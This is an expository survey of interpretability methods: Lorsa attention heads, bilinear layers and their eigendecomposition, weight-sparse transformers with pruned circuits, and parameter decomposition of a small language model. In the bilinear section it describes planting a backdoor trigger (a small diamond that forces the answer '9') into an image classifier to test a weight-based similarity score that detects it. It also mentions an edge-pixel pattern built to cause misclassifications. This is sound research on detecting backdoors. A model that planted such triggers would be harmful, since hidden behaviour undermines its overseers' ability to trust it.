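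Lorsa heads seem easier to interpret than the original attention heads. For the prompt "36+62=", six Lorsa heads in Llama 3.1 8B bring the two numbers to the final position, three for each number. The three for 36 respond to numbers from 27 to 43, to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Other Lorsa heads each attend to words about a single topic, such as the presidency, from all later positions in the text.

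In automated tests on Pythia, Lorsa heads scored significantly higher than features from sparse autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, with no clear difference in the other 15. These scores measure whether descriptions of the heads and features fit their behaviour, not whether the original model uses the same heads and features.

He et al. found that about 25% of Lorsa's units draw on more than one of the original heads, and they treat this as evidence that heads share behaviours in superposition. Luger et al. set a stricter standard, requiring an example in which no single head makes sense alone but a few heads make sense together. They know of no confirmed case in a real language model. The Lorsa unit that handles induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two heads in Pythia, but it doesn't meet this standard because both are recognisable induction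 heads. The 25% figure is therefore better evidence that behaviours are spread over several heads than that those heads can't be understood separately.

Because each Lorsa head has a single output direction, Lorsa can also split one behaviour across too many heads. It has separate induction heads for "you", for "ve", for last names, for abbreviations and for Italian text. Luger and colleagues suggest that copying may be better understood as one behaviour with many output directions. If so, a global account of induction built from Lorsa heads would be a long list of special cases, much like the split features that complicate pooled graphs.

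Most of the Lorsa heads in the 2025 study were inactive, which wasted much of the computation. OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, attributes this to the low-rank structure of attention outputs, which lie mostly in a subspace with fewer dimensions than the residual stream. The method in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) initializes each group of Lorsa heads in the subspace that one original head uses, so fewer of them start in directions where there is nothing to learn.

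### Replacing every layer

Researchers can replace a model's MLP layers with transcoders and its attention layers with Lorsa. The first of these "complete replacement models" dates from February 2026, according to the news list for OpenMOSS's software library, *Llamascopium*. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that by April, Neuronpedia users could make attribution graphs from such models for Qwen3-1.7B. Lorsa heads appear in these graphs as nodes beside the transcoder features. For each head, the interface lists the single features and the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

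A reader of such a graph can follow a path back through an attention layer and investigate why the head attended where it did, using the same set of features. The graph still describes one prompt and now depends on two trained substitutes instead of one. Neither announcement includes a figure for how often the complete replacement model predicts the same token as Qwen3, so users should check the error nodes in each graph and test important paths in the original model.

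Fixed connections between attention units would be more useful for global claims, but they have been hard to find. In induction, one head prepares the information that another head's QK circuit uses, and He and colleagues expected Lorsa to reveal many more such pairs. Their early attempts found none. Luger and colleagues suggest starting with a smaller problem, such as the head with three behaviours. A successful method should split it into three units that together reproduce its output, and the unit for years should stop responding strongly after 1986.

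## Models built so that their weights can be read

Transcoders, sparse autoencoders and Lorsa each add a trained network to a finished model, and that network may not work the way the model does. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing an architecture or training method that makes the model's own weights easier to read, and then analysing those weights directly.

The drawback is that the results don't automatically apply to the models people already use. The results matter in practice only if the new kind of model is good enough to deploy, or if ordinary models contain similar mechanisms.

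Researchers build models with readable weights in two main ways. Bilinear layers replace the usual nonlinear function with multiplication, so that one formula describes the layer on every input. Weight-sparse training forces most weights to zero, which leaves few connections to read.

### Bilinear layers

In an ordinary MLP layer, the effective weights depend on the input. Suppose a layer has two neurons and computes

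ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At the input (3, 1), both neurons are active and the layer computes 2x₂. At (1, 3), only the first is active and the layer computes x₁ + x₂. The weights are the same in both cases, so a reader also has to know which neurons are active to know what the layer computes at a given input. A layer with n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

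A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of its input, entry by entry, and applies an output matrix P:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

output = P g(x)

To read the layer, a researcher first chooses an output direction u, such as the direction that raises the score for one answer. Write w_a and v_a for row a of W and V, and c_a for the weight of hidden unit a in that direction, which is entry a of Pᵀu. The output along u is then

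Σ_a c_a (w_a · x)(v_a · x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σ_a c_a w_a v_aᵀ

Q is called the interaction matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the weight on the product x_i x_j. The entry in row j and column i multiplies the same product, so replacing both with their average changes nothing. This makes Q symmetric, and every symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular eigenvectors e_i with real eigenvalues λ_i:

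xᵀQx = Σ_i λ_i (e_i · x)²

The output is now a weighted sum of squares, with no interactions between different eigenvectors. For example, a hidden unit might compute (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Its interaction matrix has rows (1, −1) and (1, −1), and averaging the off-diagonal entries gives rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The eigenvectors of this matrix are the two axes, with eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the unit computes x₁² − x₂² for every input.

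### Reading small image and language models

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) introduced this decomposition in *Weight-based Decomposition*, and Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) extended it in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*. They started with small classifiers for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and decomposed the interaction matrix for each digit's score.

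Only a few eigenvalues were large, and keeping just ten eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. For the digit 5, the two eigenvectors with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different places, and the next two detect the lower part. Some eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues detect evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. The most important eigenvectors were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

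In one test with a known answer, the researchers trained a bilinear model to label an image "true" if it resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the picture of the 1. A square suits this puzzle unusually well, because (e · x)² is large whether the image x matches the eigenvector e or its negative.

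The weights also revealed behaviour that ordinary test images would not. In a model trained without added noise, some eigenvectors relied on pixels at the edge of the image, where digits almost never appear. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to design a pattern that changed only the edge pixels, without needing to run the model. Adding this pattern to images caused misclassifications.

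For language, they studied a six-layer bilinear transformer trained on simple stories. They used sparse autoencoders to find features at the input and output of an MLP layer, then calculated how each pair of input features affects an output feature. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". It needs two kinds of input together, a negation and a feature that promotes negative words. If their strengths are n and s, the layer can detect this combination with the product

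n × s = ¼(n + s)² − ¼(n − s)²

When only one is present, the two squares cancel, and when both have strength 1, the result is 1. A product of this kind has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size, and the real feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Predictions from those two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

They chose this circuit because it was clear, but they also checked output features more broadly in three language models. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. But they calculated it only on inputs where the feature was active, and the approximation was generally worse on other inputs. A global description also has to predict when a feature stays inactive, so these correlations overstate how much of each feature two eigenvectors explain.

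### What the eigenvectors leave open

The decomposition is exact, but its parts need not match the concepts the layer uses. Suppose a layer computes (a · x)² + (b · x)², where a and b are meaningful directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so the method returns a + b and a − b, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, instead of a and b. If a and b were perpendicular, both eigenvalues would be 1, and any rotated pair of directions in the same plane would be equally valid. A single eigenvector can also have two meanings, because its squared term responds equally to a pattern and its opposite. For example, one eigenvector for the digit 1 responds to strokes with two different slants.

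Language models pose another problem because their features must be supplied separately. An image classifier's eigenvectors can be drawn as pictures, but a direction in the middle of a language model has no obvious meaning. The sparse autoencoders that supplied features for the negation circuit depend on data and reintroduce the problem of scale. With 10,000 input features, each output feature has about 50 million possible pairs of inputs, and interference can affect all of them.

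A related type of autoencoder, described in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025), might help. Each unit is a product of two linear functions, and the autoencoder reconstructs the products x_i x_j instead of the entries of x. A bilinear layer's output is a weighted sum of those products, so apart from reconstruction error, each unit would have a single fixed weight to each output.

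Most current language models do not use bilinear layers. Many use a gated layer called SwiGLU, which computes (Wx) ⊙ swish(Vx), where swish(z) is close to z for large positive values and close to zero for large negative ones. If an entry of Wx is 2 and the matching entry of Vx is 4, a bilinear layer gives 8 and SwiGLU gives 7.86. If the entry of Vx is −4, the bilinear layer gives −8 and SwiGLU gives −0.14. The interaction matrix would therefore describe SwiGLU well on some inputs and badly on others. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg converted TinyLlama-1.1B to bilinear layers with a little further training, but an explanation of the converted model may not apply to the original.

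### Deeper networks and bilinear attention

The output of one bilinear layer is a polynomial of degree 2, so each term multiplies at most two inputs. A stack of L layers has degree up to 2^L. One way to read a stack is to decompose the last layer and then treat each eigenvector as an output direction for the layer before it. But in a model with 300 dimensions, this can give 300 eigenvectors at the last layer, 90,000 at the layer before it and 27 million at the layer before that.

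*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids this growth. It uses the weights of all the layers to calculate how much each direction between two layers matters to the final output, then removes the least important directions. The calculation doesn't require writing out the full polynomial, but it takes about 16 times as much computation when the network's width doubles.

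They applied it to a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers and could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. The effective number of dimensions at each point in the network was between 2 and 13. When they decomposed the layers separately, that number was between 83 and 229, so the simpler structure appeared only when they decomposed the network as a whole.

The first two layers turned out to be almost linear. About 90% of the weight in their interaction matrices was on products with a constant, which a bilinear layer uses to pass on single inputs. This let the researchers trace the last layer's main eigenvectors back to the image, where they looked like digits. It also means that the experiment says little about networks in which every layer does complicated nonlinear work. Depth improved accuracy only modestly:

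| Number of layers | Bilinear network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Extending the approach to a whole transformer requires replacing softmax, since an attention score is already a product of two positions' vectors but softmax is not a polynomial. Bilinear attention calculates two scores for each pair of positions and multiplies them:

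A_ij = (x_iᵀ W_QK x_j)(x_iᵀ W′_QK x_j)

The attention from one position to another no longer depends on competing positions, a dependence that is a major obstacle to reading ordinary heads from their weights. But the attention value A_ij can be negative, so a reader has to check the QK and OV circuits together. *Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a project proposal, describes a very small model in which a negative attention value and a negative OV weight combine to promote the right word.

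Each attention score is a product of four copies of the input, and multiplying it by the copied information adds a fifth, so the attention layer has degree 5. A bilinear MLP layer after it doubles the degree to 10. Twelve such pairs of layers could reach degree 10¹², and such a polynomial would have too many terms to list.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, calculate the similarity of two polynomial networks directly from their weights. The score is 1 only if the networks compute the same function, up to a positive scale factor. To test this score, they trained a backdoor into a house-number classifier that made it answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image.

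They measured how sharply each method separated versions of the model from before and after the backdoor, where 0 means no separation. Comparing outputs on normal images gave 0.09. The new score gave 0.24, or 0.43 when applied only to the output for "9". Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but an investigator would have to know about the diamond already.

This kind of global result is useful because it requires no examples of the trigger, but it needs an earlier version of the model for comparison and does not identify the components responsible. It also weights inputs as if they were random noise, so a large difference might come from inputs that never occur. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also applied the score to a two-layer language model with bilinear attention, where it showed sharper stages in training than other measures did.

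### Are bilinear models good enough to use?

Pearce and colleagues found that transformers with bilinear MLP layers reached the same loss as ordinary ones when trained for the same time, but a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. Dooms and colleagues estimated that the bilinear transformers need 6% more data to reach the same loss.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models of about 500 million parameters, one for each combination of bilinear or SwiGLU MLP layers with bilinear or softmax attention. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, although it had about 10% more parameters. Allowing for such differences, Riggs estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

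Smaller bilinear models did much worse in the same project, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for softmax. The models also normalise their queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so the algebra does not fully cover them. These results make bilinear models a realistic option at 500 million parameters, but leading models are far larger, and the gap may not stay at 4% at that scale.

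### Training with mostly zero weights

Weight-sparse training keeps ordinary nonlinear functions but gives each unit only a few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, applies it to small transformers trained on Python code. After each training step, the method sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share of weights it keeps falls gradually during the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The method also limits how many units are nonzero at a time to about a quarter.

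Because weights are set to zero during training, the model can learn to work with the few connections it has, unlike when weights are removed after training. The zeros are also in the model's own weights, whereas Drori's masks for cross-layer transcoders removed connections from a substitute for the model.

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark. They then pruned the model separately for each task:

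1. Give every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream.
2. Replace each node that is switched off with its average value over the training data.
3. Adjust the switches to reduce both the loss on the task and the number of nodes, using the same switches for every prompt and position.
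4. Stop at the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The remaining edges are individual weights of the model. At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with similar overall performance. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

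### Two circuits

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP layer turns the opening quotation mark into two signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The head's query is nearly constant, so this circuit explains both where the head attends and what it copies.

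The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in total, 9 of them in the circuit. That is few enough for a reader to inspect them all, which would help extend a claim about one task to all code. Some of the nodes kept a single meaning across the full training data, but others did not.

A circuit for nested lists shows how an explanation can predict new behaviour. The model must close either one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. If a nested list has two open brackets among 10 tokens, the average is 0.2, but after 40 tokens it is only 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close too few brackets on long lists. The unpruned model did make this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence for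 the explanation than the circuit's low loss, because the prediction was about the unpruned model and inputs outside the task.

But six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the simplified explanation have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think that tracing the circuit without examples of the task would be difficult.

### The cost of sparsity

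Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. Much of this is because graphics chips can't use their fastest circuits efficiently when zeros are scattered among the numbers they multiply. Making a model sparser also worsens its predictions unless the model is made larger. Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

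Researchers have proposed using sparse models to study dense ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second example, which involved colons at the end of a line. The experiment shows that the two models share some information, though they could use it differently.

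### Small circuits that mislead

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked understandable. But several tests suggested that the pruned circuits did not work the way the full model did.

One test used a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" if it began with a woman's name and "is" if it began with a man's, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", needed about 10 nodes. There was no reason for the full model to contain a mechanism for the nonsensical task, so pruning must have assembled one from parts with other uses.

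Pruning also changed what parts of the model did. One head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in a pruned circuit for pronouns. That circuit works only because the signals the head copies are almost zero everywhere except at the name. In another pruned circuit, a node that is positive for men's names in the full model is instead negative for women's names.

Drori then tested whether the circuits generalise like the full model. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person. Pruning used only sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the gender opposite to the second person's also gives the right pronoun. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits followed this false rule. Those circuits failed when both people had the same gender, while the full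 model was right 81% of the time on such sentences.

The original study replaced removed nodes with averages, but Drori used zero because it gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, though they would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for the simple pronoun task. The measured size of these circuits therefore depends partly on how much distortion the pruning method allows. Drori blames the pruning method and does not conclude that sparse training fails.

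A reply to the post reports similar problems when pruning graphs made by parameter decomposition, and explains how they can arise. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit contribute +3 and −3 to an answer's logit. Removing both leaves the answer unchanged, so the circuit appears complete. The reply proposes letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to remove to maximize the loss. The adversary would remove only one of the two, changing the logit by 3 and revealing the omission. The adversary needs restrictions, because it could otherwise exploit random noise to break a correct circuit.

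### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to avoid misleading pruning is to study single weights in the full model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, find the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight in a story model, for example, mattered mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

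To test a rule, they remove the weight everywhere, then restore it only where the rule applies and, separately, only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.009, that recovers 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions, since a rule that applied everywhere would recover the whole effect.

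The table shows the share of nonzero MLP weights that passed in two sparse and two dense models. The last column counts only weights whose rules reliably passed on ten new text samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
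| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In every model, more than half of the apparent successes failed the stricter test, so testing rules only on the text they were based on would have been badly misleading. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may come from noisy scores, because most single weights in a dense model have very small effects.

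A rule that passes is a global claim about ordinary text, with a clear domain and a test on new examples. But it describes only when the weight matters, not what it contributes or how it interacts with other weights. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a reliable rule, as do almost all weights in dense models. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply the same test to ordinary language models once researchers find better units than single weights.

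## Splitting the weights themselves into components

Weight-sparse training makes new models easier to read, but it can't explain an already trained model. Parameter decomposition tries to do so by splitting each of the model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the original. It looks for pieces such that any one input needs only a few of them. Unlike transcoder features, these pieces are parts of the model's own weights and work through its own nonlinear functions.

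In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) were the first to decompose a whole language model this way. The model is small, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

### Four requirements

A decomposition has to meet four requirements:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few pieces as possible.
- Removing the pieces that an input doesn't need, in any combination and in whole or in part, leaves the output unchanged.
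- Each piece is as simple as possible.

In practice, the pieces are rank-one matrices called subcomponents. A weight matrix W becomes

W ≈ Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

Subcomponent c measures how strongly the input x points along one direction, V_c, and writes that amount along another direction, U_c. Its output is (V_c · x) U_c.

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which matters for features in superposition. The earlier model stores French, Python and cookery in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart. Suppose a matrix connects them to three ReLU neurons, one for each topic. This matrix has rank two, so a standard method such as singular value decomposition splits it into two pieces, which can't match the three topics, while parameter decomposition can use three. On a French text, the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Removing any part of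 the Python and cookery pieces therefore doesn't change the neurons' outputs, and only the French piece is needed.

A mechanism may involve several subcomponents in different matrices, and researchers can group these into larger components. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely grouped them, because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. Each of its components was a complete set of parameters, so each took as much memory as the whole model. APD used attribution to choose which components should be active on each example. Later in 2025, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced the full-size components with rank-one subcomponents. It also trained a network to estimate which subcomponents the model needs for each input, and tested the estimates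 by removing random amounts of the others.

At about the same time, Chrisman and colleagues proposed a related method, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D). It also looks for directions in parameter space that few inputs use, but it reconstructs gradients instead of the weights. These gradients describe how small changes to the parameters would affect the output on each example.

Early work was mainly on toy models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer, trained to perform induction. The decomposition recovered the expected two steps. The query and key matrices in both layers, and the value matrix in the first, each used a single subcomponent. The second value matrix used 11, probably because it has to carry the identity of one of 128 possible tokens.

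Bushnaq and colleagues' adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) adds an optimiser that searches for the most damaging removals, and a penalty that discourages a single subcomponent from serving several unrelated functions.

### Estimating what each input needs

VPD gives every subcomponent a causal importance g at every position in the text. A value of 1 means the output depends on the subcomponent there, and 0 means it should be removable. A second neural network learns to predict these values from the original model's activations.

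To test the predictions, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.6, the mask can't fall below 0.6. The masked model should match the original whatever the values of r.

Nobody can test every combination, so SPD chooses r at random. VPD also uses adversarial masks, where an optimiser adjusts r to make the masked model's output differ as much as possible from the original model's.

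Suppose one subcomponent adds 2 to a token's logit and another subtracts 2.

| What remains | Change from the original logit |
|---|---|
| Both subcomponents | 0 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Only the one that adds 2 | +2 |
| Only the one that subtracts 2 | −2 |

Removing both components together would wrongly suggest that they are unnecessary. The same problem can make pruned circuits in weight-sparse models misleading. Under the stricter requirement, both components are important because neither can be removed alone.

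The example also shows why random masks are a weak test. If both subcomponents had an importance of 0, random masks would change the logit by 0.67 on average, while adversarially chosen masks could change it by 2. With 100 such pairs affecting the same logit, random masks would typically change it by about 8, because most of the errors cancel, but adversarially chosen masks could change it by 200.

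### The five parts of the training objective

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | The KL divergence between the original model's output and the masked model's, with random masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence, with masks chosen to increase it |
| Importance minimality | The sum of g^p over all subcomponents |
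| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
| Delta penalty | The squared difference between each weight matrix and the sum of its subcomponents |

The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the third term closer to a count of the subcomponents with nonzero importance. The last term keeps the leftover part of each matrix small. VPD always gives this leftover an importance of 0, so the adversary can remove it too.

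The frequency penalty is necessary because a rank-one matrix can still do two unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent's job depended on whether its input was strongly positive or strongly negative. If a subcomponent has an importance of 1 at n positions, the penalty is proportional to

n log₂(1 + n)

One subcomponent that is important at 8 positions has a penalty of 25.4. Two that are each important at 4 positions have a combined penalty of 18.6, so splitting lowers the penalty. The importance term would be 8 in both cases, so splitting would not change it. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this is the best penalty, and they say the field lacks a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

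### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq and colleagues split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, leaving out the token embeddings. Training used only about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 are important at each position, or about 2% of those in use.

The table shows how well the decomposition predicts text with different parts of it kept. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

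| What remains | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents raises the loss by 0.23, so the typical probability of the right token falls by about a fifth. The explanation for each position therefore leaves out something that matters. Training directly on the conditions in the last two rows would almost remove the gap. Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to, because the subcomponents could then reproduce the outputs without capturing more of the original computation.

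### Comparison with transcoders

Replacing all four MLP layers with VPD components raised the loss less than replacing them with per-layer or cross-layer transcoders that had a similar number of active units. But transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations, whereas VPD learns to reproduce the final output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared.

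Those transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained on the original model's activations, and in that setting the best raised the loss by only 0.18. When each transcoder instead received inputs that included the errors of earlier ones, the increase was about 2.9 to 3.5. VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting. I think this stability matters more than the best score, because a transcoder that corrects for other transcoders' errors does something the original MLP layer never did.

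To compare how interpretable the two methods' units were, the researchers showed a language model several texts on which a unit was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked the model to find the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000), while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The any-combination requirement explains the difference. If training split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the copies marked as unimportant could still be switched on, and together they would produce too large an output.

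A second test is less convincing. A larger per-layer transcoder contained more than one match for 57% of the features in a small one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But VPD subcomponents often have no close match in another run, which also keeps this percentage low. Across random seeds, the average similarity between a subcomponent's output direction and its closest match was 0.48, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.81 for ordinary per-layer transcoders and 0.44 for those trained on the final output. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a claim about a particular subcomponent should at least hold when someone repeats the decomposition.

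### Attention behaviours spread over several heads

In this model, one matrix holds the query weights for all the heads in a layer, and another holds the key weights. A subcomponent can therefore act in several heads at once, and most do.

Splitting both matrices also splits the attention score. For a given head, the score between positions i and j is

s_ij = Σ_c Σ_d (V_c · x_i) (U_cᵀ R U_d) (V_d · x_j)

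apart from the small leftover parts of the matrices. Here c runs over the query subcomponents and d over the key subcomponents, and R is the rotation for the distance between the two positions. The sum has the same form as QK attributions over features, but its units come from the query and key matrices themselves.

The middle factor is fixed for each head and distance. Bushnaq and colleagues adjust it for the lengths of the vectors and the usual signs of the activations, and call the result the static interaction strength. The signs come from data, so this measure depends on data as well as the weights. The data-dependent interaction strength on a particular text is the whole term, including the two activations.

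The second layer uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, which makes 720 pairs, few enough to plot for every head and distance.

One head in this layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others do the same to a lesser degree. The plots suggest that a single pair of subcomponents causes this in all of them. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens, and they interact most strongly at short distances. Removing the pair's query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the previous token, though the evidence for this is weak.

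The same query subcomponent also interacts with a key subcomponent for punctuation, line breaks and some common words. This pair makes different heads look back different distances for the most recent boundary in the text.

A third behaviour depends more on the content. One query subcomponent is active on verbs such as "is" and "seems", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", because two key subcomponents respond to those words. Its activation alone would have suggested that it matters for every "is". Most of the interaction is in one head. The rule is crude, since "is" can also attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

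These accounts are close to global claims, because the same few subcomponents explain attention on many texts and their interaction strengths are mostly fixed. But softmax still makes the share of attention each token receives depend on the other tokens' scores. Findings from the second layer may also generalise poorly, because it uses only 848 subcomponents, fewer than half as many as any other layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is faulty.

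### One prediction, traced two ways

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. To see why, the researchers estimated new importances for this prediction alone, then connected the remaining subcomponents in an attribution graph. Each edge multiplies the source's activation and importance by a gradient, which measures how strongly the target responds to a small change in the source. The calculation blocks paths through other subcomponents, so it counts only direct effects.

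The graph has 150 subcomponents, and two paths contribute most:

- Subcomponents in the first MLP layer respond to "princess". The last attention layer carries this information to "lost", where it promotes "her". The query and key subcomponents on this path are active on almost every token, so the attention is part of the general previous-token behaviour.
- Subcomponents in the first and third MLP layers recognise "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely.

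Repeating the search without random or adversarial masks produced a graph with only six subcomponents, nearly all of them from these two paths. On its own, this graph predicted "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. But when an adversary could partly restore the omitted subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The large graph still gave 0.443 under the same kind of attack.

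The six subcomponents are therefore enough to produce "her", but they leave out whatever stops the model from predicting something else. Bushnaq and colleagues think this problem affects much circuit research, because most methods choose components without adversarial tests. Their larger graph is more faithful but harder to understand, and they didn't try to explain all of it.

The graph for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the first graph, which has 150. The six-subcomponent graph for "prince" predicts "his" even when the text says "princess". This suggests that the model predicts "his" by default and that "princess" has to override it.

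### Rewriting one subcomponent by hand

Because a subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, a researcher can change what it writes without changing when it activates. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that are active almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the output direction of one subcomponent to promote the letter "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

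The paper compares the edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to a weight matrix. With 10 training examples, LoRA changed less of the surrounding text than the hand edit did but had more side effects elsewhere. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures.

Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked an easy case. The edit is still evidence about this subcomponent, because they predicted the effect from the subcomponent's role and then observed it in the full model. The edit doesn't show that the other 10,000 subcomponents are equally easy to edit. The subcomponent also helped LoRA, since the researchers used its importance to find LoRA's training examples.

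### Can explanations of single inputs be merged?

The main reason to want removable pieces is that explanations of different inputs should then combine. Suppose input x₁ needs the set of components S₁ and input x₂ needs S₂. The union condition says that a model containing both sets should still give the right output on each input:

f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁)

f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₂)

If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of components that matter on inputs x₁ and x₂, their union should explain the model's behavior on both. This is because components with an importance of 0 must be removable in any combination without changing the output. On x₁, any component that is only in S₂ has an importance of 0, so including it should make no difference. A researcher could then merge explanations of single sentences into an account of how the model closes brackets or handles pronouns, and eventually of the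 whole model. Pooled attribution graphs don't have this guarantee, because they can join edges that were never active on the same input.

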